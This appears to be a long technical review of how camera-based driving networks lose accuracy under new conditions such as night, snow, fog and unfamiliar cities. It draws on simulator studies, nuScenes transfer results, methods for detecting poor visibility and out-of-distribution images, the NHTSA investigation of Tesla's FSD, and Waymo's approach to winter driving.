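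Changes that occur together can cause fewer or more errors than the sum of their separate effects. Darkness and fog both hide distant pedestrians first, so fog at night may hide people the detector would have missed anyway. But a network that recognises people by their outline and the colour of their clothes may manage with either cue alone and still fail on a winter night, when bulky coats change the outline and darkness removes the colour.

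### Factorial tests

A factorial test varies several conditions, or factors, in combination and keeps everything else the same. For two factors, such as darkness and city streets, it needs four scores: one with neither, one with each alone and one with both. The scores show what darkness costs in the country and what it costs in the city. If the two costs differ, the factors interact:

interaction = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

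If the result is zero, the two changes together cause a loss equal to the sum of their separate losses. If it is negative, the combined loss is larger than that sum, and if it is positive, the combined loss is smaller.

Each additional factor at least doubles the number of combinations to test, and researchers cannot control when it snows on a particular street. They therefore run most tests of combined conditions in simulators.

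Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested networks that take a camera image and output steering and throttle. They ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that uses recordings of real drives. After each step, VISTA renders what the camera would see from the car's new position, so the car can leave the recorded path.

The five factors were the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). Most of the networks trained on a rural road on a dry summer day with cars. The researchers then changed one, two or three factors and had each network drive 100 episodes in each new condition. Each episode lasted 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 steps per second, unless a failure ended it early. At that length, a car that failed in 12% of episodes would fail about once a minute.

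The table gives the average loss across networks, relative to each network's score in its own training conditions.

| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 68.8% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
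| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Rural to urban, spring to summer, day to night | 72.9% |

City streets and darkness together reduced success less than either change did alone. The combined loss would have been 62% if the separate losses added up, and 52% if each change removed its share of whatever success the other had left. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see again at night.

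### What the averages hide

The scores of a single network point to another explanation. This one builds on BLIP-2, a large model trained on images and text, and it scored as follows with dry weather and cars:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% |

Darkness lowered this network's score by 8 points in rural scenes and raised it by 24 in the city, an interaction of +32 points. Rain also raised its city score, to 80.7%, which street lighting cannot explain. VISTA's scenes come from real recordings, so the dark and wet city drives were probably on different streets from the dry daytime ones, or in lighter traffic. The dry daytime streets may have been harder to drive. If so, the test did not hold everything else constant, and part of the 31% loss from rural to urban comes from one difficult set of recordings.

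The very large losses for season and night are hard to interpret for a different reason. The networks that started in spring and autumn appear to be small and trained on only five recorded drives and one drive, respectively, while the averages for other changes include much stronger networks. The loss from autumn to spring by day was 85%, but the loss from summer to spring was 15%. A difference that large probably comes more from the networks than from the seasons, so it is too early to conclude that a change of season combined with darkness is especially harmful.

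The reported 7% loss for rain seems to come from one of the strongest networks. Rain appears only in city scenes, so only a network already trained in a dry city could be tested on rain as a single change. One network with BLIP-2 features had that training, and its score of 93.1% in the rainy city matches the reported loss. The 31% loss for darkness averages over weak and strong networks, so comparing the two figures makes rain look milder than the evidence warrants.

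The five factors allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, and the detailed results cover 16 of them. Snow and winter always appear together, so the test cannot separate their effects. None of the 16 combinations includes a winter night.

### Pretrained features

A network's starting point made more difference than anything else in the study. A plain network learns everything from the driving recordings. Mallak and Maalouf also tried passing each image through a large general model, which stayed unchanged, and training only a small network to turn the resulting descriptions into steering. For the general model they used BLIP-2, CLIP or DINO, the last of which learnt from images without labels.

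| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Plain vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

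Both plain networks scored 100% in their training conditions, so tests on more of the same road would have shown no difference between them.

Pretrained features probably help because the large models learnt from a much wider range of images than the developers' own footage, including pictures of cities, snow and darkness. The small network was never trained to steer through snow, but the features it receives may change little between a snowy road and a dry one.

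Under two changes, the networks using CLIP and DINO features scored just below 85%, so Mallak and Maalouf overstate the result slightly when they write that these networks stay above 85% under two or three changes. The rise in scores from two changes to three doesn't mean that a third change helps, because the BLIP-2 network's average for three changes covers only three environments, including a snowy country road where it scored 98.7%. Grouping that network's results by scene is more informative, since it averaged 96% in nine rural environments and 77% in six urban ones.

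BLIP-2 is also far too slow for driving, at over two seconds per image, and the simulator evidently waited for each result. Even DINO, at about 40 milliseconds per image, was slightly too slow to process 30 images per second on the researchers' hardware. DINO and CLIP features are still more practical for a real car, because they gave most of the benefit with a small fraction of the delay.

A transformer given a short history of 16 frames averaged 49.2% in new conditions, compared with 57.2% for one given a single frame. The 16-frame version already failed often on the road it had trained on, where it scored 61.0%. Mallak and Maalouf describe it as more resilient to a first change because its score then fell only to 60.5%, but it had much less room to fall.

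### Choosing what to film

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* also recommends winter footage. When a single factor changed, a plain transformer trained on a snowy road scored 98%, while one trained on the summer road scored 65%. These averages cover different tests, so the gap is not strong evidence for training in hard conditions. Only one of the 16 environments differs from the snowy road in a single factor, and it is the same kind of road with animals instead of cars. The summer network's average includes the city and the night. Over all new conditions, the summer network did slightly better, with 52.4% against 50.9%. The example car's makers have no snow to film, and this study gives them little reason to think they are worse off without it.

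The paper's figure for the value of more data is also too high. It reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training set from 5 recorded drives to 14, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. With summer footage in both cases, the average rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points for almost three times as much data. Training on one autumn drive gave 51.5%, better than training on five spring drives. That could mean the choice of footage matters more than the amount, or that results from such small training sets vary a lot by chance.

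Adding new kinds of footage helped most where the network had scored lowest. When the BLIP-2 network also trained on footage of the rural road at night, its score on dry city streets by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although it had never trained on city footage. Adding daytime city footage as well raised its score in the rainy city to 93.1%. In the snow its score fell from 99.1% to 94.1%, which may be chance. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from more varied footage and how much from more footage in total.

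*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) makes a stronger claim for variety, but its experiment used vehicle positions instead of images. Its mixed training set also included traffic from Miami and Austin, the two test cities, which may explain why it gave better results than an equally large set from elsewhere.

### From Singapore to Boston

The closest real test of how a model trained in the tropics performs elsewhere uses nuScenes, a dataset that researchers have split by city since at least *xMUDA* (2019). They train a network on the Singapore scenes and test it on the Boston scenes. *SV-WAM* (2026), which tests a driving network on nuScenes, describes the same arrangement of six cameras for both cities, so differences in lenses and mounting should have little effect on the results.

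Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, trained three kinds of network on Singapore alone and on both cities, then tested them on Boston.

| Task in Boston | Trained on Singapore | Trained on both cities |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in 3D (mean average precision) | 10.2 | 16.5 |
| Drawing a map of the surroundings (mIoU, %) | 43.5 | 76.0 |
| Planning a path (average error) | 1.05 m | 0.87 m |

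Networks trained without Boston footage were 38% worse at detection and 43% worse at mapping there. These figures probably exaggerate the harm from moving to a new city. The networks trained on both cities had more than twice as much data, and they had probably trained on some of the test scenes, since the test covers all the Boston scenes. A network can also map a street well by memorizing it.

Planning tests allow a better comparison because several include both a Singapore-trained planner and one that has learnt from Boston data. The errors below are average distances between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds, measured in Boston.

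| Study and planner | Trained on Singapore | With Boston training | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naeinian and colleagues, LAW | 1.11 m | 0.60 m (Boston only) | 85% |
| Yasarla and colleagues, SparseDrive | 1.01 m | 0.67 m (Singapore, then Boston) | 51% |
| Qian and colleagues, UniAD | 1.05 m | 0.87 m (both together) | 20% |
| Yasarla and colleagues, VAD | 1.16 m | 1.11 m (Singapore, then Boston) | 5% |

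The first row comes from *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026), and the SparseDrive and VAD results come from *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025). All the Singapore-trained planners had errors of slightly over a metre, so most of the variation comes from how much each one improved with Boston footage. These errors were also measured on recordings, not in closed-loop tests.

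Naeinian and colleagues report a much smaller increase in error for the same planner, 28%, because they compare its error in Boston with its error in Singapore. But Singapore seems to be the harder city. Planners tested in the city where they were trained erred by 0.87 m in Singapore and 0.60 m in Boston. Comparing both planners in Boston removes that difference and gives the 85% increase.

#### The opposite direction

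Errors can be far larger when a model moves from Boston to Singapore. Tested in Singapore, the LAW planner had an error of 5.86 m when trained in Boston, compared with 0.87 m when trained in Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues suspect the switch from right-hand to left-hand traffic. Light is another likely cause. Man, Gui and Wang (2023) point out in *DualCross* that all the Boston scenes are in daylight, while Singapore has both day and night. A network trained in Boston is therefore tested on a new city and on darkness at the same time. In the other direction, only the city is new, because the Singapore training data already includes daylight.

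Driving on the other side of the road need not cause errors if a system knows where the lanes are. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a driving program that uses maps instead of camera images. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, a version trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realistic driving, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. A camera-only network has to find the lanes itself, so it may still make errors. Roads also differ in other ways. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), programs from Singapore drove substantially better in Boston and Pittsburgh after adapting to each city.

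The loss also varies within a city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a SparseDrive planner trained in Boston had errors of 0.61 m in Boston, 1.06 m and 1.08 m in two districts of Singapore, and 1.32 m in a third. These errors are far below LAW's 5.86 m, so the choice of planner matters at least as much as the district.

*HierDAMap* (2025) compares a change of city with changes of light and weather, using the same design of map-drawing network. Without adaptation, the network scored 11.9% mIoU when trained on Singapore and tested on Boston, 10.9% from Boston to Singapore, 8.8% from day to night and 34.2% from dry weather to rain. These scores give only a rough ranking, because the test images differ between these cases and a network may recognise streets in the rain that it learnt in the dry. They suggest that moving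 between cities can hurt a mapping network about as much as moving from day to night.

#### Reducing the loss

Pretrained features gave less consistent results in Naeinian and colleagues' tests than in VISTA. After training in Singapore, a planner that used DINOv2, a successor to DINO, erred by 3.7 m there and 3.8 m in Boston, so its relative loss was small only because it was inaccurate in both cities. The best result came from I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of images. One version, pretrained without labels on nuScenes and then trained to drive only on data from Singapore, erred by 0.62 m in Boston, as little as its counterpart trained in Boston.

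The unlabelled images apparently came from both cities, so the network had seen images of Boston before the test. The results also look unstable. Another version of I-JEPA, tested in Singapore, erred by 0.95 m after training in Boston but by 2.50 m after training in Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues trained each network only once, so they cannot say how much such results vary between training runs.

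A small amount of labelled footage is a safer remedy. Yasarla and colleagues trained SparseDrive further on a random 5% of the Boston training data, and its error fell from 1.01 m to 0.77 m. The full Boston set brought it to 0.67 m, so the 5% sample gave about 70% of the improvement. The sample amounted to roughly six minutes of driving, but it came from many drives, and six minutes on one street would probably have helped less. The collision rate improved more slowly, from 0.24% to 0.22% with 5% of the data and to 0.12% with all of it.

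Developers who have no labels for a new city can generate training images of it. CityGen takes the lanes and object positions from Singapore scenes and redraws them in the style of Boston, using descriptions that another model writes from unlabelled Boston images. Training first on these generated images raised the detection score from 10.2 to 13.1 and the mapping score from 43.5% to 50.8%. When the descriptions came from Singapore images, the detection score still reached 11.2, so more than a third of the detection gain came from the extra images rather than from Boston's appearance.

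Adapting a model to several changes in one step can make it less accurate. Man and colleagues tested a common method in which one network is trained to identify which city an image came from, while the driving network is trained to produce image features that make this impossible. Using this method to adapt from Boston to Singapore lowered the score for mapping vehicles from 17.6% to 13.0%, because the mixture of a new city and darkness disrupted the training. Adapting to the city first and then to the full mixture of day and night raised the score to 18.8%. In SHIFT, adapting gradually through dusk also worked better than adapting in a single step.

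### The example car in Oslo

The car uses the same cameras in Oslo, so the focal length and mounting height stay the same, but almost everything else about its images changes. The table separates effects that researchers have measured under similar conditions from those inferred only from physics or from other kinds of test.

| Change | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sun below the horizon for about 18 hours a day | Detectors trained by day lose 50–63% of their score at night | Measured on real images |
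| Snow | The same detectors lose 16–24% | Measured, but the country changed too |
| Noon sun at 6.7° | Detection falls by about 20% at dawn and dusk | Measured in simulation |
| Unfamiliar streets and vehicles | Planned paths err by 5–85% more | Measured in Boston |
| Bare trees and snowbanks | Some objects become harder to recognise | Inferred from edited photographs |
| Traffic on the right | The car misjudges which lanes are oncoming | Inferred |
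| Thick coats, hoods and sledges | The car misses more people | Inferred |
| Longer exposures | Moving objects blur and dark areas look grainy | Inferred from camera physics |
| Salt and slush on the lens | Patches of the image disappear | Inferred |

Adding up the percentages in this table would not give a meaningful total, because they come from different networks and use different scores, and several rows overlap. A new city, for example, already includes new vehicles.

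A snowy evening would be the hardest common case, and none of these studies measured it. One of the detectors trained on clear American days found 55% of people in clear weather, 47% in snow and 36% at night. If snow and darkness each removed the same share of detections together as they did separately, it would find roughly 55 × (47/55) × (36/55), or 31%. The true figure could be higher, because snow on the ground reflects street light and makes dark coats stand out, or lower, because falling flakes shine in the headlights.

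The stopping distance of 23 m from 50 km/h assumes braking at 6 m/s². If packed snow cuts that to 2 m/s², the car needs 55 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 74 pixels high at 23 m and 31 pixels high at 55 m. The detector therefore has to recognise people at less than half the size in the conditions where it is already weakest.

The car's makers could start with darkness, the condition with the largest measured loss, by collecting night footage in Singapore. This footage would lack snow and Norwegian streets, but it would give the network examples of headlamps, street lighting and grainy images. They could then record a few hours of winter driving in Oslo and label a small sample from many different streets, with extra images of buses, trucks and snowploughs.

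They should also keep some Oslo streets out of the training set and film each one four times, by day and by night, with and without snow. Parked cars and passers-by would differ between visits, so one street would not be enough. With several dozen streets, comparing the four scores would show how much snow lowers the score by day, how much darkness lowers it on bare roads, and whether the two together lower it by more than the sum of those drops.

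## Recognising poor or unfamiliar conditions on the road

The example car's makers can't film every combination of street, light and weather. They can either keep the car away from conditions they haven't filmed, or design it to detect when its view is poor or a scene differs from its training data, and then slow down, stop or hand over to a driver.

### Limits on where and when the car drives

The operational design domain of a driving system is the range of places, light and weather in which its makers intend it to work. A car can check some of these limits with only a clock, a calendar and a map. Suppose it may drive only on dry roads with the sun at least 30° above the horizon. In Singapore it could drive for about eight hours on any dry day. In Oslo it could drive for about nine hours on a dry day in late June, but not at all from late September to late March, because the sun never gets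 that high.

A weather forecast can rule out a day of snow, but it won't predict a fog bank in one valley or dust blowing across one stretch of road. A car can therefore meet conditions outside its domain in the middle of a trip, and it has to detect them.

The system also has to notice poor conditions early. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and take over at 80 km/h travels 67 m before braking and another 41 m while braking at 6 m/s², a total of 108 m. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, the system therefore has to warn the driver when it detects the fog, because a warning given when a stopped lorry first appears would come too late.

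### Checking the camera's view

The simplest checks look for a blocked or blinded camera. Slush on the lens stays in the same part of the picture while the street moves past, so a program can look for patches that don't change as the car drives. It can also detect glare by counting the pixels at maximum brightness, and compare the images from two cameras whose views overlap.

Fog is harder to detect because a smooth grey image might also show an overcast sky or the back of a lorry. Lane markings can help, because their contrast fades with distance at a rate that depends on the density of the fog. If a marking 10 m away has a contrast of 0.37 and an identical one 40 m away has 0.15, then

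β = ln(0.37 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (40 − 10) = 0.03 per metre

which corresponds to a visibility of 100 m. The car can then choose a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see. This method fails if snow covers the markings.

Developers can also train a network on labelled examples to recognise poor visibility. Such a network also depends on its training data, so one trained on fog and glare may not recognise a dust storm.

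Every check also needs a threshold, and false alarms make it hard to choose one. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of every 1,000. A checker detects 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its warnings are correct, so drivers will soon ignore them. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the dangerous minutes.

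### Why a model can be confidently wrong

The car could also use the network's own confidence, and slow down when it drops. A classifier usually calculates confidence by giving each class a score and converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the list of classes has no entry for "unlike anything in training". For example, if a network trained to recognise only cars, buses and trucks is given an image of a snowplough, it might give the three classes scores of 1, 2 and 6. Its confidence in "truck" would then be 98%, but only because "truck" scored far higher than the other two classes.

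A network's confidence can rise as images become less familiar. Suppose a network has learnt that an upright shape darker than the road is probably a person, and that at the usual contrast this cue gives log-odds of 3, a probability of 95%. Against snow, a signpost may have twice that contrast. If the network's score grows in proportion, the log-odds double to 6, and the network assigns a 99.8% probability to the post being a person. Training didn't correct this score because no training image had such strong contrast.

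Signal loss causes a different kind of confident error. If an image is too dark to show a pedestrian, the pixels where the pedestrian should be look like empty road, and the network labels them as road with high confidence.

Developers can improve calibration by dividing all the scores by a constant called the temperature. If a network is 95% confident but right only 73% of the time, a temperature of 3 lowers its confidence to about 73%. But the right temperature depends on the conditions. The networks tested on SHIFT were much more poorly calibrated at night, and a temperature chosen on sunny images would not correct that.

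Another option is an ensemble, a group of networks that developers train separately on the same data. Networks that agree on sunny streets can disagree at night, so disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar conditions. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) cites a study by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles handled rotated and displaced images better than single networks did. However, running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and all five may have learnt the same shortcut from the same images.

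### Distance from the training data

A program can measure how far a new image is from the training images instead of relying on the network's confidence. One method, which Sikar and Garcez credit to Lee and colleagues, uses the list of numbers that a network calculates from each image just before it assigns a class. The program records the average list for each class and how much the numbers normally vary. It then measures a new image's distance from the nearest class average in units of that variation. A difference of 6 is therefore suspicious for a number that usually stays within 2 of its average, but ordinary for one that often varies by 10.

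Sikar and Garcez propose a simpler measure that compares only brightness. A histogram records the share of an image's pixel values at each level from 0 to 255. For each level, their program takes the smaller of two images' shares, and it adds these up:

overlap = sum over all levels of min(share in image 1, share in image 2)

If a histogram has only three brightness levels, and one image is 20% dark, 50% medium and 30% bright while another is 60% dark, 30% medium and 10% bright, their overlap is the sum of the smaller share at each level, or 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. Identical histograms have an overlap of 1.

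To find how large a shift in pixel values was safe, the researchers recorded drives around two circuits in a simple simulator. They raised or lowered every pixel by up to 120 levels and compared the networks' steering with the correct steering. At a shift of 120 levels, a network was clearly no longer steering. At 80 it could barely follow the road, and the researchers treated shifts of up to 40 as safe. In the first image they examined, a shift of 40 gave an overlap of about 0.40 with the original. They therefore propose that the car compare each camera image with a random training image and hand control to a person unless the overlap exceeds 0.40.

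They also compared random pairs of images and published the overlaps for 20 pairs, which are enough to test the rule:

| Change in brightness of the second image | Range of overlaps | Overlaps below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61–0.92 | 0 of 20 |
| 40 levels darker or brighter | 0.26–0.72 | 14 of 40 |
| 80 levels darker or brighter | 0.15–0.38 | 40 of 40 |

The rule rejects every image with a shift of 80 levels, but also about a third of those with a shift the researchers consider safe. The result depends heavily on which training image the program happens to pick. For one pair, making the second image 40 levels darker increased the overlap from 0.62 to 0.69. Comparing each camera image with many training images would be more reliable.

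A histogram also ignores where the pixels are. A pedestrian 30 m away covers roughly 0.05% of a two-megapixel image, so if glare hides that person and little else, the overlap hardly changes. Yet a harmless grey morning could change it enough to return control to the driver. The experiment illustrates how to set a threshold, but it covers only uniform changes in brightness, and the steering never affected the next image. Any method based on distance is also limited because unfamiliar images aren't always dangerous. A network may handle snow on rooftops well but miss a pedestrian in a scene that looks ordinary.

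### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the most prominent camera-only driving system. The version sold to car owners is supervised, so the driver has to watch the road and intervene. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars' driving system and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates and to warn the driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian and another crash caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

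On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, mainly because it adds newer model years. It lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, and six more recent incidents for investigators to examine.

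The investigators are mainly concerned about late or missing warnings. In the crashes they reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, so the agency believes some may be missing from the count.

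Tesla has been more confident in public. According to NHTSA's summary of the first phase, which has the same title, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA lists 15 such statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate.

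In the same letter, the regulator asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A softer alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to miss a real warning. The regulator also asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

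Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or any other outcome by early December 2026.

### Signal loss or missing training images?

Glare and dust can completely hide a vehicle from a camera, and a car with no other sensor then cannot detect it. The nine crashes fit this explanation, but they would look much the same to an outside observer if the camera had captured the vehicle and the network had failed to recognise it.

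The recorded video could help to distinguish the two causes. If a person can outline the vehicle ahead in the frames before a crash, the image still contained the information needed to detect it, so signal loss cannot be the whole cause. The regulator has asked for these recordings.

To establish that Tesla's training images lacked fog or glare, investigators would need to know what the data contained. A failure to respond to a visible vehicle would not prove it, because a network trained on plenty of foggy images can still miss a faint shape, and a later part of the software can discard a correct detection. NHTSA has asked how many images of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used for two versions of its visibility checker, but not how many it used for the network that detects vehicles.

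Nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often FSD fails in fog without a figure for how far it drives in fog. The regulator has requested monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but this will not show how many of those miles were in fog.

Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three crashes, which suggests that the images in those cases contained signs of poor visibility that the older software missed or reported too late. Better software could correct this failure even if the vehicle ahead remained invisible.

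The photon-counting claim is partly plausible. If it means that the network uses the sensor's raw measurements, the network could preserve faint differences in bright areas that ordinary image processing discards. But no processing can recover detail from pixels saturated by severe glare.

### Driverless services in new climates

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, describes four steps for adding snow to its operational design domain in Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025):

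1. Its cars collect data in snowy places, including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. They have covered tens of thousands of miles there, in everything from a light dusting to a whiteout.
2. Engineers extend the existing system instead of building a separate one for winter. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.
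3. The company tests the result on public roads, on closed courses where cars can safely lose traction on ice, and in simulation.
4. It opens the service with rules, based on local conditions, for when the cars may run.

Using one system for all weather is consistent with the ACDC results, in which a single network trained on every condition beat four specialised ones. Waymo also uses each car as a mobile weather station that shares its measurements with the rest of the local fleet, so the first car to reach a fog bank can help the others avoid it, which a forecast could not do.

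This is the company's own account and includes no error rates or crash figures for snow. The snowy mileage is less than a thousandth of the 100 million driverless miles that Waymo says inform its newest system. Developers can compensate by showing a network its rare snowy images more often during training, but repeating images doesn't add new situations.

Tesla limits the hours of its driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the service extended its closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in October 2026. Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

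The sun sets in Austin at about 7.15 p.m. in early October, so an 11 p.m. limit reduces how much the cars drive at night but still leaves them working in the dark for almost four hours. Musk's explanation does not show why driving would be safe at 11 p.m. but not at midnight.

Musk also says that cameras can see very well in the dark when the AI counts photons. A rough calculation partly supports this. At 23 m, the stopping distance from 50 km/h, a kitten 15 cm tall covers about 6 × 10 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If each pixel receives 100 photons and the kitten reflects 5% less light than the road, the difference is too small to detect in a single pixel, but over all 60 pixels it is 300 photons, about four times the random variation. It is harder to tell the kitten from an oil stain or a patch of newer tarmac, which can differ from the road in brightness by just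 as much.

Detroit should provide a harder test. Both companies had cars on its streets in November 2026, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Comparing only their crash counts would favour whichever company parks its cars more often when it snows. For a useful comparison, both would need to publish how far they drove in snow and how many hours they suspended service.

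### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars. Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light to an object and back, which takes about 200 billionths of a second for an object 30 m away. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark and can detect a kitten by its shape, whatever its colour. If its beams are 0.1° apart, three or four rows of them will hit a kitten 15 cm tall at 23 m. Radar measures distance by timing radio waves and can also measure an object's speed directly, but it shows much less detail.

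Fog also weakens lidar signals, because its droplets scatter infrared laser light about as strongly as visible light and a pulse has to cross the fog twice. At a visibility of 100 m, lidar receives only 5% of the light it would receive in clear air from an object 50 m away, while a camera keeps 22% of the object's contrast. These figures somewhat understate lidar's performance relative to the camera's, because lidar can use timing to separate a distant echo from light reflected by nearby fog. Fog barely weakens car radar, because its waves are about 4 mm long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide.

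The table shows what to expect from the way each sensor works, not the results of a test.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Loses contrast and fine detail | Works normally | Works normally |
| Low sun ahead | May lose part of the image | May pick up some extra noise | Works normally |
| Dense fog | Loses distant objects | Loses distant objects and picks up false echoes | Works almost normally |
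| Falling snow | Loses small patches of the image | Picks up echoes from flakes | Works almost normally |
| Snow on the road | Cannot see lane markings | Cannot see lane markings | Cannot see lane markings in any weather |
| Slush on the sensor | Loses the covered area | Loses the covered area | Has a shorter range |

The best argument for using only cameras is that they make cars cheaper, which can lead to a larger fleet that encounters more rare situations. Tesla has stated that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. This driving is an excellent source of unfamiliar scenes, from snowploughs to minibuses. Using only cameras also means the software doesn't have to choose between conflicting readings when radar indicates an obstacle but the cameras show a clear road. If the software always followed the radar, the car would brake for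 bridges and metal signs.

Cost is now a weaker argument against lidar. According to Potter, the carmaker Rivian puts the price of a lidar at a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

Dmitri Dolgov, who leads Waymo's technical work, argues that camera-only systems stop getting safer too early, however much data and training their developers add. One reason to expect this is that more driving data reduces only the errors from unfamiliarity, so errors from signal loss make up a growing share of the total. Nobody has shown publicly where this limit lies or whether a camera-only car that reached it would be safer than a human driver. Comparing the safety records of Tesla and Waymo can't settle this, because the companies also differ in their software, maps and where they operate.

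Extra sensors also help a car to recognise its own errors. If radar tracks a vehicle 40 m ahead but the network that processes the camera images finds an empty road, the car can detect that something is wrong, even if the network assigns full confidence to its output. In several of the Tesla crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and radar could have exposed this kind of error.

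A camera-only car could still be safe in bad weather if it always recognised poor visibility in time and slowed down or stopped. It would be out of service more often than a car with radar, and might not run at all in thick fog. But its safety would depend entirely on its visibility checks, which the US regulator suspects of failing in Tesla's cars. For a driverless service in a northern winter, the case for adding at least radar is therefore stronger than the case for cameras alone.
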